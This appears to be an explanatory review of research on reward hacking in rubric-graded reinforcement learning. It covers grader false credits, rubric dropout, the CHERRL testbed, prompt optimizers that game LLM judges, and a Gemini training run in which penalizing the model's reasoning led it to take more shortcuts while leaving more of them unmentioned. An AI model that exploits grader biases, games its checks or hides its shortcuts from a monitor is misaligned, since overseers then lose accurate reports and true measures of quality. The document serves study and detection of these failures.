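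Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, then grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the grader treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out. In the remaining 29.4%, the response contained only something related to what the criterion required. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general more than the weaknesses of one model.

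GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the training runs, although it had wrongly passed only two to four times as many criteria before training. The two counts use slightly different definitions of an error, but the comparison suggests that training magnified the difference between the graders. A developer who chose a grader by its agreement rate alone would underestimate how much the choice matters.

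Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each question, and calculate how much less probable those responses are when the policy sees only the question. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training score kept rising until the end of each run or very near it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

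### Criteria the rubric leaves out

A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the earlier landlord example, even a perfect grader would have given reply C a score of 100%, although the reply told the tenant to stop paying rent.

Like a labeling model, the panel measures only part of the gap. Misapplied criteria cause the difference between the training score and the panel's rubric score. Missing or badly weighted criteria and the panel's own mistakes contribute to the rest.

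To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's medical responses with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.9), relevance (1.1), conciseness (2.9) and overall (1.0).

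A plausible explanation is how the rubrics distribute their points. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer includes than every way an answer can go wrong. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. With those weights, the total score rises by about 13 points even though the responses got slightly worse at avoiding errors. The evidence is only correlational, however, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with different weights.

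Better grading reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality rated without the rubric fell by 2.26 points under GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 under GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Misapplied criteria therefore seem to account for more than half of the loss under GPT-4o-mini in both subjects, and criteria missing from the rubric could account for much of the rest.

Neither HealthBench nor the warning sign would have shown that criteria were missing. Both were still improving at the end of the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model in that run. HealthBench is also a set of rubrics that puts about three quarters of its weight on things a response should contain, and the warning sign measures only how well the policy has learned its rubric.

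The panel is also a proxy, and its two sets of verdicts contradict each other. Its members agree with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that is weak evidence about their overall ratings without a rubric. Recent model judges tend to penalize padding, and the trained policy wrote much longer responses, so some of the preference for the original model may be a bias against length. Mahmoud and colleagues did find more incorrect claims in the longer responses, though a longer response can contain more errors even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Doctors' ratings of the two sets of responses would be better evidence. The panel may also share errors with the training graders, since OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both of those graders. Shared errors would make the exploitation rate too low.

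### Dropping criteria at random

If a fixed set of criteria causes the problem, one remedy is to keep changing the set. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded responses to questions from outside the training data.

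Without any remedy, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on the hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. These experiments support the earlier result but aren't fully independent of it, because both studies come largely from the data company Scale AI and use the same weak grader and the same collection of training rubrics.

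Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. The size of the science decline may also depend on the maximum response length, because every late response from the policy trained without dropout reached it.

As a remedy, they remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so all 16 responses in a group must be scored on the same reduced rubric. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

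The method should mostly weaken rewards that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other evenly across four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. A policy that relies on one easy criterion therefore gets a much noisier reward than one whose responses are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

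| Test | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's best score | Its average score, steps 400–600 | Average gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard subset | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| HealthBench, hard subset | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half of the criteria removed at each step, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because chance tends to inflate the highest of many noisy scores. Finding the peak also requires regular checks by the stronger judge, so dropout is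 more useful to a developer who can't run them. Dropout requires no extra computation and barely changed the training score.

Dropping criteria didn't help in every case. For the smallest model on medical questions, dropping half the criteria left the stronger judge's score late in training unchanged and widened the gap by 2.5 points. For the largest model, dropping 60% gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

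Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's responses differ most, did worse than ordinary training, with a late medical score of 27.0% compared with 28.2%. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

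### Judges with a known bias

In these experiments, nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the training grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which researchers choose the error themselves. One judge scores a response against the rubric. A second judge checks for an irrelevant feature, and the reward is

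reward = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature)

If researchers treat the rubric judge's score as the target, the proxy gap is half the share of responses with the feature, so it can't exceed 0.5. They can track it exactly at every training step.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks), with a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a particular format, a tone of blessing, or praise for the response itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. They dated the start of exploitation to the training step when both the gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds.

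| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a ratio below 1 means that the feature is more typical of failures. Exploitation started later when the ratio was lower, probably because the rubric score was then pulling the policy away from the feature. If the ratio were unrelated to timing, this order would appear in both datasets by chance one time in 36, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. A feature's initial frequency probably matters too. Wang and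 colleagues think the other two combinations showed no exploitation because the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. If they are right about the odds ratio, a policy first exploits the errors that usually accompany good work, which a reviewer is less likely to notice.

The bonus always reduced the gain from training, but it didn't always leave the policy worse than the original model. That model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training with the rubric judge alone raised this to 47.4. Policies trained with a bonus for words or tone scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, while the policy given a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1. On VerInstruct, all three exploited biases left the policy worse than the original model on a separate test of instruction following. The rubric judge also has errors, and training on its score alone slightly lowered the model's results on a writing test.

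Because the start of exploitation is known, researchers can also use CHERRL to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed and searches for the step where the change began. The agent saw the reward but not its two components. Over the six runs, its best version misjudged the starting step by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 for general-purpose coding agents. Monitors that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases, probably because a stylistic shift is visible only when responses from different stages are compared. All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, whereas a real grader has many.

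### When the grader reads an explanation

Optimization can exploit a grader without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. In the compliance reviews, a judge checks whether the system's stated reason for a decision means the same as the human reviewer's. One revised prompt raised the pass rate on this check from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The new prompt had moved the explanations' wording closer to what the judge favored.

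Precision is different from explanation quality, so the explanations may have improved a little. Most of the compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. But repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a 57-point rise.

Another of Wahi's systems revised the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision deleted the judge's entire rubric. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. On average, those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the revision. Wahi proposes treating a judge's verdict as advice that fixed checks can overrule. A check that the ratings exist would have caught this mistake, but fixed checks cannot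 establish that an explanation is sound.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model's written reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the reasoning as well. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the mistake, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the mistake is an example of why Google has a policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026,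 *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted the model's mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement.
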